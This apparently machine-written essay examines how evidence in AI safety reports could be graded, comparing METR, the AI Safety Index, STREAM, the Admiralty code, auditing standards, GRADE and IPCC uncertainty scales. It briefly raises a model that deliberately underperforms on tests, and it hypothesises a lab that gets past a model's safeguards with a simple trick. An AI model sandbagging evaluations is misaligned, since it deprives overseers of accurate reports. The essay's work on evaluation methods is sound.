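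METR also says that it did not put much weight on benchmarks of how models tend to behave, or on artificial demonstrations of misalignment. Few reports are this open about discounting evidence, and it keeps readers from assuming that everything mentioned counted equally. However, METR does not express the weight as a number or a grade. For the capability and behaviour findings, it also relied on "noteworthy absences of evidence", whose value depends on how hard METR and the companies looked.

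### Grades for companies in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies, not its sources. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

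Most of the evidence came from public documents, including system cards, research papers, company policies, test results and press investigations. The institute also sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, and the other four did not. Survey answers stand out in the sheets the experts graded from, and the institute published both the sheets and the answers, so readers can see whether a point comes from the survey or from a public source.

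Two of the survey questions cover any financial ties, governance ties or material commercial dependency between the company and each outside evaluator. The answers make the phrase "independently tested" much more informative, although they come from the company, which has a reason to play down such ties.

The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot independently verify individual company claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. It also preferred primary sources from the companies to secondary reporting. That preference is right for establishing what a company has promised, but it favours the company, which has the most to gain, when the question is whether it kept the promise.

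Readers of the index can inspect the evidence but not how each expert weighted it. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators, so each expert decided which mattered most, and individual grades are confidential. An A and an F from two experts would average to a C, as would two Cs, so the published result would not show the disagreement.

The letter grades also make small differences look larger than they are. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If all seven experts had graded every domain, raising three of their 42 grades by one step would have restored the C+. Google DeepMind kept its C with a score of 2.01, barely above the minimum of 2.0. The institute helpfully prints the scores beside the letters, but headlines usually include only the letters.

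A low grade may reflect poor safety work or poor transparency, and the institute acknowledges that the two are difficult to distinguish because companies control what they disclose. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so a company that does not respond loses credit there and also gives the experts less evidence elsewhere. Another indicator in the same domain records whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. This indicator measures agreement with a policy more than openness about evidence. Because a company's overall grade mixes safety work, disclosure and policy positions, a safety report that needs evidence about one of the company's models would do better to cite the particular entry in the grading sheets.

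### STREAM, a standard for reporting tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist of what a developer should disclose about a test of dangerous chemical or biological capability. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It covers only benchmarks, not uplift studies or red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

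The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Relevance:** which threat the test concerns, what results would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying capability, and an example question with its answer.
- **Construction and grading:** the number and type of questions, how the developer set and checked the grading rules, and who or what did the grading.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods the testers used to draw out the model's ability.
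- **Performance:** representative scores, the uncertainty around them, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baselines:** how people did on the same test and how the developer recruited them, or another comparison and the reason for using it.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion and its link to the evidence, what would have changed it, forecasts for the near future, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreement.

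At most 23 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives that depend on whether people or a model graded the answers and whether the test has a human baseline. Each criterion has three possible ratings. A report partially satisfies a criterion if it includes a minimum set of details, and fully satisfies it if it also includes all or most of a longer list.

STREAM also has a rule for details that are too dangerous to publish. The developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and prints a statement from that body in the model report. Readers can then rely on someone other than the developer, much as they can with METR's redaction statement.

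McCaslin and colleagues stress that the STREAM standard assesses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A weak test described in full can score higher than a careful test described in two lines. A good STREAM score therefore means only that readers have enough information to judge the evidence themselves.

### How three model reports compared with STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist in October 2025 to three reports from that spring, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers rated each criterion separately, and all three then met to settle differences. They invited each company's safety team to object before finalising the ratings. The researchers had all helped to write STREAM, so they were applying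 their own standard, but they published their reasons for each rating.

Eight of the 23 criteria were fully satisfied by at least one report, another eight were partially satisfied by at least one, and no report met the remaining seven. Individual tests met fewer criteria. In the o3 report, a test on laboratory protocols met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partially, and a set of long questions on biological risk met 8 of 22. No test in the Claude 4 report met more than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19.

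The reports came out before STREAM, so they were not breaking an existing rule. Reed and colleagues chose these three partly because they were among the most detailed available. Some developers had published no report for their leading models, or too little about their chemical and biological tests for a comparison. The results therefore probably make the industry of spring 2025 look better than it was. They may not describe the reports of late 2026, since the researchers had the impression that model reports had become more detailed over time.

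The missing details could change a reader's conclusion. OpenAI's report used a single-answer multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory work. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which looks like no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have had a ceiling that hid the difference. OpenAI disclosed the format but not how it might affect the scores, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when the o3 report came out.

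Gemini 2.5 Pro's report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, because they took a harder version of the test than the model did. Even so, the same scores leave a very different impression when readers can compare them with experts' scores and not only with those of earlier models.

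All three reports used some version of the virology test, but none gave both human experts' scores and confidence intervals. Google DeepMind left out the scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic left out the intervals. Each company could have filled its gap by copying a competitor, which is why Reed and colleagues think much of the improvement would be easy.

The seven criteria that no report met include an example question, a full description of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The missing description of elicitation matters most when a result is negative. Readers most need an example question when the test is private. Anthropic used 33 private questions on biological weapons, and without an example a reader cannot tell whether they tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. A developer could publish an example with the dangerous details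 removed, as OpenAI had done in earlier work.

### Verdict words in system cards

System cards usually compress all this evidence into a short verdict, such as that a risk is "low" or "very low", or that the developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability.

A developer may be unable to rule out a capability because the model did alarmingly well, or because the tests were too few or too easy to settle the question. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards were a sensible precaution in either case, but readers cannot tell from the phrase "could not rule out" alone which case applied. A report that restates the phrase as "found to be dangerous" misrepresents the original claim.

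"Low" needs much more support, because it is a claim about the world that could be false. It is also ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, so a low risk could be a catastrophe that is unlikely or a minor harm that is likely. Readers also can't tell from the word how good the evidence is. A developer might write "low" after a large uplift study, or after a red team with little access spent a week and found nothing. Bengio and colleagues warn against relying on evidence from such red teams, because they often miss faults.

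Readers could tell these meanings apart if each verdict came with the results behind it and the results that would have reversed it. The three reports from spring 2025 did not provide all of this. OpenAI had set "indicative thresholds" in advance, but Reed and colleagues wanted it to share them more publicly. Anthropic more helpfully published a threshold for each benchmark, but did not state how results would combine into a higher or lower verdict. The commentator thezvi made a similar complaint about Anthropic's much later card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Under STREAM, developers should connect the conclusion with the evidence, but they need not grade each piece of evidence. A report could therefore satisfy the checklist without showing which inputs most influenced the verdict.

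Developers can reasonably reply that the science is young, that results often point in different directions, and that a rigid formula could force a verdict nobody believes. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative set of results, published in advance, that would signal a substantially higher risk. The developer could revise the set as new information came in. The AI Safety Index goes further and recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. A quantitative threshold would make it clear when the verdict should change, but the verdict could still be wrong if the benchmark contained errors, as FrontierMath did before it was corrected.

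*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper, argues that the burden of proof should fall on whoever makes a reassuring claim. If a paper claims that a model is safe enough, below a threshold of concern or adequately safeguarded, and nobody can reproduce the result, readers should count that against the claim. The principle is sound for verdicts of "low", with an allowance for evidence that an independent body has checked in private. It applies less strongly to verdicts of "cannot rule out", because a developer that errs in that direction has usually taken more precautions than it needed.

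### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance mostly recommends disclosure. Under the Canadian guidance from ISED, evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer so that readers can judge possible bias and decide whether more independent testing is needed. Evaluators aren't asked to rate their own credibility or the strength of their results. The amount of detail should depend on how much risk the system poses and who will read the report. A published summary, a briefing for a government body and a list of vulnerabilities for the developer can each include different information.

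ISED cites AI 800-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as a statement of best practice for disclosing evaluation results. It describes its own proposals as consistent with that document, though the proposals extend beyond automated tests. ISED also points to a reporting template from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but warns that overly rigid formats could encourage gaming.

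The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a model report before they put the model on the market. The report explains how they assessed and reduced the most serious risks. They must justify their conclusions rather than only list methods and scores, but the Code sets no scale for grading the evidence. The report goes to a regulator, so the public may see only part of it.

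*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* describes the Code as one of several policy instruments that have begun to formalise transparency duties and that treat peer-reviewed research as an input to governance. Peer review is a crude proxy for credibility, and requiring it would exclude nearly everything in a system card. Researchers, rather than these policy instruments, have proposed finer distinctions. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

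## Rating the source separately from the statement

Intelligence officers also work with inputs of varying credibility, and a source's reliability doesn't settle whether a particular report is true. Many officers therefore use the Admiralty code, also called the NATO system, which gives every report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) traces the code to the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division in the Second World War.

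### The twelve grades

The definitions below paraphrase STANAG 2511, a 2003 NATO standard that later doctrine has replaced. They are based on the text Dragos copied out for a research forum.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | Tried and trusted; officers can depend on it |
| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, but some doubt remains in this case |
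| C | Fairly reliable | Used occasionally before, and deserves some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | Used before, and unreliable more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | Used before, and deserves no confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Never used before |

| Number | Credibility of the information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Certainly comes from a different source than the existing information on the subject |
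| 2 | Probably true | Independence is not guaranteed, but earlier reports make it likely enough |
| 3 | Possibly true | Too little confirmation, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 4 | Doubtful | Tends to conflict with earlier reports or known behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | Flatly contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts markedly with known behaviour |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Nothing is known that would allow a comparison |

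The "target" is whatever the officers are watching, which in an AI safety report would be the model. Officers must choose the letter for the source and the number for the information independently. Probably true information from a usually reliable source gets a B2, and information from the same source gets a B6 if nobody can judge whether it is true.

Suppose that a developer whose earlier safety statements have mostly held up announces that its new model cannot break into a company's network without expert help. Nobody outside the developer has tested this. The developer gets a B for its record. If its previous models also failed at such attacks, the claim fits what is known and gets a 3, so the rating is B3. If nobody had ever measured this ability, the rating would be B6. A rater might also argue for a 4, because each new model has been better at cyberattacks than the last, and a model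 that failed at this one would break the trend. The code works better for a target with settled habits than for AI models, which change every few months.

Now suppose that an unknown laboratory reports that it can get past the same model's safeguards with a simple trick. Two established institutes then succeed with the trick, using their own software and their own access to the model. The rating is F1. The F means only that the laboratory has no record, although readers used to school grades or to the AI Safety Index may take it for a fail. F1 is the stronger of the two ratings, because the institutes' results would stand even if the laboratory had been careless. If the institutes had only rerun the laboratory's code, they could have repeated its mistakes, and the finding would be rated 2 at most.

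### Whether raters keep the scales apart

*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarises a study by Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) of how officers rated reports during a US Army field exercise. Of the reports that carried ratings, 87% had a letter and number in matching positions (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), and 74% were rated B2.

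The officers may have followed the instructions and still given matching grades, since reliable sources should produce more true reports than unreliable ones. But a rating given to three reports in four does little to help anyone sort them. In a 2019 critique of the code, Irwin and Mandel suggested that raters favor B2 because it presents the information as valuable without making them look overconfident or uncritical.

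In a follow-up by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course rated reports for which their instructors had set correct answers. They differed from the instructors about 15% of the time on the letter and 49% of the time on the number. A flow diagram that took them through the decision one simple question at a time did not help.

Samet then tested 37 Army captains who were close to finishing an intelligence course, in two sessions two weeks apart. In one task, he gave them the letter grade for a report's source and asked how likely each number grade for its information was, then did the reverse. Ten captains treated the two grades as independent, as the Army's manual required. The other 27 expected the grades to go together, with a source rated C most often providing information rated 3. When Samet asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgements independently.

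The sample was small, and Samet had excluded 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions because some of their answers were incoherent. The results may therefore make the code look better than it is. More than 80% of the captains blamed its problems on officers who used it badly, but Samet put more of the blame on the scales.

His reasoning is persuasive. If reliability means how often a source's reports turn out to be true, and nothing else is known about a new report, the source's record is also the best estimate of whether that report is true. The rater must then base the statement's number on that record, and a reader may count the record twice. Suppose three-quarters of a developer's past claims proved true. Starting from even odds, that record makes its latest claim 75% likely. If the rater gives the claim a high number because of the record, and a reader treats the number as separate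 support of equal strength, the odds rise from 3:1 to 9:1, and the claim looks 90% likely.

### How readers combine a letter and a number

Samet also asked the captains how likely an event was if a report with a given rating predicted it. On average they gave 96% for A1, 75% for E1, 38% for A5 and 14% for E5. Their estimates fell by about 15 percentage points for each step from 1 to 5, and by about 7 for each step from A to E. Samet left F and 6 out of this task because neither expresses a level. The closest figure for the invented F1 is the 93% that the captains gave to a report marked 1 with no letter, compared with 67% for B3.

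The captains mostly agreed on the order of the ratings but not on what each one meant. Their estimates for "fairly reliable" ranged from 40% to 80%, and so did their estimates for "possibly true". Two readers of a report rated C3 (fairly reliable, possibly true) could therefore disagree about whether the event was more likely than not.

More recent evidence doesn't fully support the idea that the number dominates. Kelly and colleagues showed 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public ratings with no report attached. Both grades had large effects of about the same size. The analysts thought information rated E1 was somewhat more likely to be accurate than information rated A5, but there was no clear difference for the other mixed pairs. Samet's captains had a concrete event to think about, an attack on a camp, which may have drawn their attention to the information.

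The wording of the question also mattered. When Kelly and colleagues asked how trustworthy the information was, the analysts favoured the rating with the better letter in all three comparisons, and the public did so in two. Calling a finding "trustworthy" in a report may therefore lead readers to think mainly about who produced it, even if the writer meant the finding itself.

The evidence is less clear on whether mixed ratings confuse people. A 2023 study found that analysts' answers changed more between two sittings when the letter and number disagreed. Kelly and colleagues reanalysed its data with a different measure of error, and the pattern disappeared. In their own experiments, answers were steadiest when the letter and number disagreed moderately, as in A3.

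### Proposed repairs

Samet proposed replacing the two grades with a single probability that the report is true, based on everything known, including the source's record. Officers would still keep each source's record up to date, to help them manage their sources and judge reports about which they knew nothing else. Of the 37 captains, 21 liked the idea of a single scale.

A single number would remove the double counting and the vague words, but it would have two drawbacks for AI reports. Readers who trust a developer less than the rater does can't adjust the number, because they don't know how much of it came from trust. The rater also needs practice with feedback, so that about 70% of the claims rated at 70% prove true. Samet expected formidable problems with this even in the Army, where raters can later see whether an attack happened. Many claims about AI risk may never be settled that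 clearly.

Irwin and Mandel objected that the criteria for the grades are imprecise, and drew up a list of questions for analysts to consider when evaluating information. They later suggested having many people rate the same item and combining their answers. This would cancel out some of the random disagreement that Samet found, but it wouldn't correct the tendency to choose B2, since every rater has the same reason to choose it.

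Icard, whose work Kelly and colleagues cite as an alternative, replaces the 36 combinations with nine. Raters classify the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false, and each combination has its own description. This would suit AI reports in one respect, because a developer that ran a weak test in good faith needs a different label from one that hid a bad result. But raters would have to judge honesty, which outsiders can seldom do, and few evaluators would print "dishonest" beside the name of a company they depend on for access.

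### Describing sources in words

American intelligence agencies also describe their sources in prose. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, issued *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Intelligence Community Directive 206). With a few exceptions, it requires sourcing information in every distributed version of the analyses it covers. According to FAS's *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities*, the directive's first version, from October 2007, applied to all significant information on which an analysis's judgements or confidence levels depended.

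Directive 206 provides for citations in the text or in an appendix, source descriptors and source summary statements. A source descriptor covers one source, and a source summary statement covers all the sources behind a judgement. Analysts should combine citations, descriptors and summary statements in whatever way is clearest, without listing every source.

ODNI's companion Directive 203, which also sets out terms for likelihood and confidence, lists factors that can affect a source's quality. These include the source's access, motivation, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, and possible deception. Most of these apply directly to AI. Access could mean whether a tester had the model without its safeguards, and age could mean which version the tester used. Deception could cover a developer that concealed a bad result or a model that deliberately underperformed.

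Company A, the invented developer whose model failed 30 written questions about virology, might get this descriptor:

> Company A built the model and profits from its sale. Its own evaluation team, which has run such tests for several years, tested the release version in the month before launch. No outsider has seen the questions or the transcripts.

Directive 203 strongly encourages source summary statements, which should assess the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole. If the report writer also had an outside uplift study, the statement might read:

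The conclusion that the model gives novices little help with biological weapons rests mainly on an outside uplift study of an earlier version. Company A's test of the current version supports the same conclusion, but only weakly, because it used only 30 written questions. Both tested the model with its safeguards on. The largest weakness in this evidence is that no source shows what the model can do without them.

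A reader learns more from these four sentences than from "B3", including which source the conclusion depends on and what new evidence might overturn it. They also show how much each source contributed, which METR's evidence table does not.

Prose also has drawbacks. Two writers could describe the same source differently, and a reader can't sort a hundred descriptions by strength. A writer who doesn't want to offend a developer can also soften a warning until it disappears. The experiments on the Admiralty code compared grades only with other grades, so they don't show whether readers make better judgements from descriptions. A report could use both, with a short grade beside each input and a summary statement under each main conclusion.

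### What auditors presume about evidence

Financial auditors have long faced a problem like the developer's, since most of the records they examine come from the company under audit. Their standards address this with presumptions that hold unless the auditor has a reason to depart from them. The main standards are AS 1105, from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and International Standard on Auditing 500.

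Auditors presume that evidence from an independent outside source is more reliable than evidence from inside the company. But internal records become more reliable when the company has effective controls over how staff produce them, and an outside source deserves less weight if it lacks knowledge of the subject. This second exception applies to the official ARC-AGI-3 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI knew better than the independent tester how to run its own model.

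Evidence that auditors obtain directly also outranks evidence they obtain indirectly. An auditor who counts the stock in a warehouse has better evidence than one who asks the manager how much is there. In AI evaluation, a reviewer who runs the test has better evidence than one who reads the developer's answers to written questions. Direct work still has to be competent. An outside tester with only an afternoon and a restricted model may learn less than a reviewer who reads the full transcripts of a thorough internal test.

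Finally, auditors prefer original documents to copies, including digitised copies, whose reliability depends on the controls over conversion and storage. For an AI report, the original is the full record of a test run. The system card summarises that record, and a news story about the card is one step further away. Details can be lost at each step, as when press coverage of Astra's 99.9% score left out the harness.

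These presumptions are simpler than the Admiralty code and probably easier to apply, because a rater can usually establish whether evidence is internal, indirect or copied without judging anyone's character. They also sensibly place the burden on the developer, which has to show that an exception applies if it wants full credit for an internal test. But auditors can normally insist on seeing a company's records and refuse to give a clean opinion if they are denied access, while most AI evaluators see only what the developer agrees to share.

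### Giving credit to good internal work

Developers can object that under any rating by origin, a low letter for the company would count against even its most careful work. They have the unrestricted model, the training records and the most computing power, so their tests may be the best anyone has run. Defenders of the code can reply that the letter is only half of the rating, and the number is meant to credit a good result from a doubtful source.

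Samet's figures give this reply some support. His captains thought a report rated D2 was 64% likely to be right, compared with 48% for B4, so a good number more than made up for a poor letter. But it is difficult to get raters to give a poor source a good number. Officers in the field exercise mostly gave matching letters and numbers, and those in the classroom chose the wrong number about half the time. A developer rated C would often have got a 3 as well, regardless of how good its test was.

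The definitions are a bigger problem, because the number measures agreement with other information, not the quality of the work. Suppose one developer tests its model for an afternoon, while another spends six weeks on fine-tuning, expert testers and an uplift study. Neither finds a dangerous capability, which matches the results for their earlier models, and nobody outside the two companies has repeated either test. Both results get a 3, and neither can get a 1 until another source confirms it.

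The code handles unwelcome discoveries even worse. If a careful internal test is the first to show that a model can help make a weapon, the finding contradicts all earlier reports, so the standard's wording suggests a rating of 5, "improbable". Raters who followed it would give the lowest credibility to the result that readers of a safety report most need to take seriously.

So the reply works only if the second scale instead measures how well the evidence supports the statement. The auditors' exception for effective controls suggests how a developer could earn a high mark on that scale without anyone repeating the whole test. The developer could set its test plan in advance, keep a record of every run, including those it doesn't publish, and let an outside reviewer compare the record with the plan. A reviewer who found no gaps would have good reason to trust the result, whatever the developer's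 track record on other matters.

Each reliability letter should also cover a narrower range of information. Samet suggested separate reliability ratings for the different kinds of information that a frequently used source supplies. A developer might get a B for its benchmark scores, which others often check, and an F for its assurances about catastrophic risk, because nobody has counted how many proved true. A single letter also doesn't show whether a claim serves the company's interests. A developer that reports a weapons risk in its own model is usually acting against its commercial interest, so its report deserves more belief than an equally well-supported assurance that the model is safe. A report that the model is good at cyberattacks is harder to interpret, because the same skill helps sell the model to security firms. A source descriptor can explain these interests in a sentence.

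## Rating studies and whole bodies of evidence

The Admiralty code has no scale for how well a study was done, or for how strongly a group of studies supports a claim. Doctors, climate scientists and toxicologists have each developed a scale for this. Each field had to decide how much credit a study should get for its method before anyone looks at its result. Critics say the toxicologists' answer favours the companies whose products are being tested.

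### GRADE, the medical system

More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Cochrane reviews must use it, and Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) explain how in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*.

Raters give one grade to all the studies of an outcome taken together, so a single review can contain several grades. A review of compression stockings on long flights has a high grade for preventing deep clots without symptoms, a moderate one for clots in surface veins and a low one for swelling. An AI safety report would likewise need separate grades for help with biological weapons and help with cyberattacks.

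The starting grade depends on study design. Randomised trials start at "high", because random allocation makes the groups alike in everything except the treatment. Other studies start at "low", because patients who chose a treatment may differ from those who did not. Some raters now use a newer tool that starts every study at "high", but they normally take two levels off non-randomised studies, which brings those back to "low".

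Raters then consider five reasons to lower the grade. The AI examples in this table are not part of GRADE.

| Reason to lower the grade | Example from medicine | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | In a study of back surgery, the surgeon rated the results and knew who had had the operation | Graders know which answers came from the developer's new model |
| Inconsistency | Trials give widely different results and nobody can explain why | Two testers' scores differ, and neither the model version nor the harness explains the gap |
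| Indirectness | Most trials of a heart treatment enrolled people who also had diabetes | Written virology questions stand in for practical help with a weapon |
| Imprecision | So few patients took part that the treatment could be helpful or harmful | The model attempted only 30 tasks |
| Publication bias | Fourteen small studies of a haemorrhoid treatment, most with heavy sponsor involvement, reported large benefits | A developer ran many tests and published a few |

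A serious problem lowers the rating by one level, and a very serious one lowers it by two. The total reduction is usually no more than three levels, and no evidence can be rated below "very low".

There are also three reasons to raise a grade, which raters normally apply only to studies without randomisation:

- **A large effect.** Cyclists who wore helmets had about a third of the odds of a head injury (odds ratio 0.31, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.37). Bias alone is unlikely to produce a difference that big.
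- **A dose-response pattern.** Patients on lower doses of the painkiller rofecoxib had 1.33 times the usual risk of cardiovascular events, and those on higher doses had 2.19 times the risk.
- **Biases that work against the finding.** Private for-profit hospitals had higher death rates than non-profit ones, although their patients were probably less ill. A fairer comparison would probably have made the difference larger.

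The final grade is "high", "moderate", "low" or "very low". According to NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, "high" means that the raters are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. For people who write medical guidelines, the GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Handbook* defines the grade as how confident they are that the estimate is good enough to support a recommendation. This second meaning suits AI thresholds better, because a developer deciding on safeguards may not need to know a model's exact success rate if it can be confident that the rate is above or below the threshold.

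### GRADE applied to an uplift study

The earlier example of Company A included an outside uplift study of its model. Suppose the study randomly assigned 40 novices to plan a laboratory procedure with or without the model. Four of the 20 with the model succeeded, compared with three of the 20 without it.

The study starts at "high" because it is randomised. It loses a level for indirectness because the researchers tested an earlier version of the model with its safeguards on. The model's users were 1.33 times as likely to succeed, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 5.2, so the model could have cut the novices' success to a third or multiplied it by five. An interval this wide lowers the rating by at least one more level. Taking off one level makes the evidence that the model gives novices little help "low", while a stricter rater would take off two and arrive at "very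 low". Neither grade implies that the researchers did anything wrong.

Few AI evaluations are randomised trials, however, and applying GRADE's starting grades to the rest would be a mistake. Randomisation prevents differences between groups of people from distorting a comparison, but a benchmark usually has no such groups. Its main weaknesses are poor elicitation, leaked answers and faulty questions, none of which randomisation would fix. If every benchmark started at "low" and then lost a level for indirectness, most of the evidence in a system card would be rated "very low", and the grades would separate strong evidence from weak no better than the Army officers' B2 ratings did.

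GRADE already has an exception that fits AI better. Healthy people's colons almost never perforate spontaneously, so a large, representative series of colonoscopies can give high-certainty evidence of how often the procedure causes a perforation, even without a comparison group. Likewise, if a model breaks into a well-defended test network unaided, nobody needs a control group to know that the model did it. Evidence that a model has an ability could start with a rating of "high" if the testers have ruled out cheating and leaked answers, but evidence that it lacks one should start lower unless they can show that they tried hard to elicit it.

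A finding of zero events can still earn a good rating if the sample is large enough. None of the 2,821 passengers in the stockings studies developed a clot with symptoms, and Schünemann and colleagues allow raters to consider such evidence "high" if the researchers assessed the outcome appropriately. By the same calculation as for Company A's 30 failures, zero clots in 2,821 passengers is consistent with a rate as high as about 1 in 940. But appropriate assessment is much harder in AI, because a tester may not know what prompt or tool would have made the model succeed, whereas a doctor knows how to look for a clot.

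The idea of biases that work against the finding would apply well to AI evaluations. For instance, the harness that discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning on ARC-AGI-3 could plausibly only have lowered the score, so the result is good evidence that the model could do at least that well but poor evidence that it could do no better. A report could grade those two claims differently.

### Two problems with grading a changing model

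A drug stays chemically the same for decades, so reviewers can pool old and new trials. AI developers replace or update their models within months, and each update makes earlier tests less direct evidence about the current model. With little guidance, raters would have to decide whether a new version had changed enough to lower the old evidence's rating by one level or two. They could at least state how old the evidence is and what has changed since.

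The other problem is that nobody can repeat a test once the developer withdraws the model or the tester's access ends. GRADE handles this badly because Schünemann and colleagues advise raters to record inconsistency as "none" when only one study exists for an outcome. A test that nobody else could run would therefore keep its grade, while one that two teams ran with conflicting results might lose a level. Few of the model-benchmark pairings in the Evaluation Cards collection had results from more than one party, so this rule would often reward secrecy. An AI version of GRADE should record inconsistency as "not assessed" when there is only one test, and should withhold the top grade from a result until someone has tried to repeat it.

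GRADE's usual rule for combining outcomes is worth keeping. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, the overall grade is usually the lowest among the outcomes critical to the decision. If a developer has moderate-quality evidence about cyberattacks and very low-quality evidence about biological weapons, its evidence for an overall verdict of "safe to release" would be rated very low. Averaging the two ratings would hide the most important gap, the weak evidence about biological weapons.

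### How far GRADE raters agree

Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, asked 25 people to rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Ten were students of research methods and 15 were members of the group that developed GRADE. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the reliability of two raters' grades rose as follows:

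| Raters | Overall impression | With GRADE |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| GRADE group members | 0.27 | 0.72 |

The specialists' first impressions agreed with one another no more than the students' did, so experience alone did not help. Agreement improved greatly with GRADE, though some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same evidence a second time. All the raters had also completed two training exercises.

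*Applying the GRADE tool in systematic reviews* reports less favourable results. Two reviewers independently graded 51 outcomes in one medical review. Their agreement on the overall strength of evidence was 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement. They agreed well about consistency (0.84) but barely about precision (0.18). They gave the same answer about directness in only 41% of cases, because one of them judged all the evidence to be direct.

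That last disagreement would matter most for AI, where nearly every test is a proxy for the real risk. Evaluators would need written rules about which proxies are close enough, and practice applying them to the same examples. Cochrane's guidance recommends that two people rate the evidence independently and then agree on a rating, but Mustafa and colleagues found that consensus ratings were no more reliable. Where the two independent ratings differ, an AI report could print both, so that readers can see which judgements are contestable.

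### The mistaken date for Himalayan glaciers

Climate scientists have to combine measurements, computer models, theory and expert judgement, so their evidence is more like an AI evaluator's than medical evidence is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses this research, changed its methods after an embarrassing mistake.

Raloff's *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error* quotes a paragraph from the IPCC's 2007 report that gave a "very high" likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 or sooner if they kept shrinking at the present rate. Science Media Centre's *Glaciologist responds to doubts over Himalayan melt* traces this claim to a report by the conservation organisation WWF that was not based on peer-reviewed research. MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) attributes the error to news reports. Both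 accounts could be right if WWF relied on those news reports.

In January 2010, the IPCC (2010) conceded that the paragraph used "poorly substantiated estimates" and that its authors had not properly applied the panel's standards of evidence. The panel stood by its broader conclusion that mountain regions would lose glaciers and snow faster during this century, leaving less water for the people who depend on them.

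The Hindu reported that the glacier claim was one of several controversies that led the panel to request an independent review in March. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, published that review, *Climate change assessments* (2010), in August. The council judged the panel's process successful overall but wanted stronger procedures. According to Deccan Herald (2010), it found that the review process behind the mistaken claim had failed to examine the existing scientific literature and take account of experts' comments.

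The authors had broken existing rules, and a confidence label made the mistake worse. Readers presumably took "very high" to mean that someone had weighed the evidence for 2035. The council also criticised the summary of the part of the 2007 report that contained the error. According to Footprint News, the summary dealt with uncertainty mainly by attaching confidence levels to statements. An AI developer that writes "low risk, high confidence" without showing its reasoning could mislead readers in the same way.

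### The IPCC's evidence and agreement scales

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, took up the council's main recommendations on uncertainty. Under their method, the experts who write a chapter make two judgements about each key finding:

- **Evidence** is "limited", "medium" or "robust", depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. It is generally strongest when several independent lines of good evidence point the same way.
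- **Agreement** is "low", "medium" or "high".

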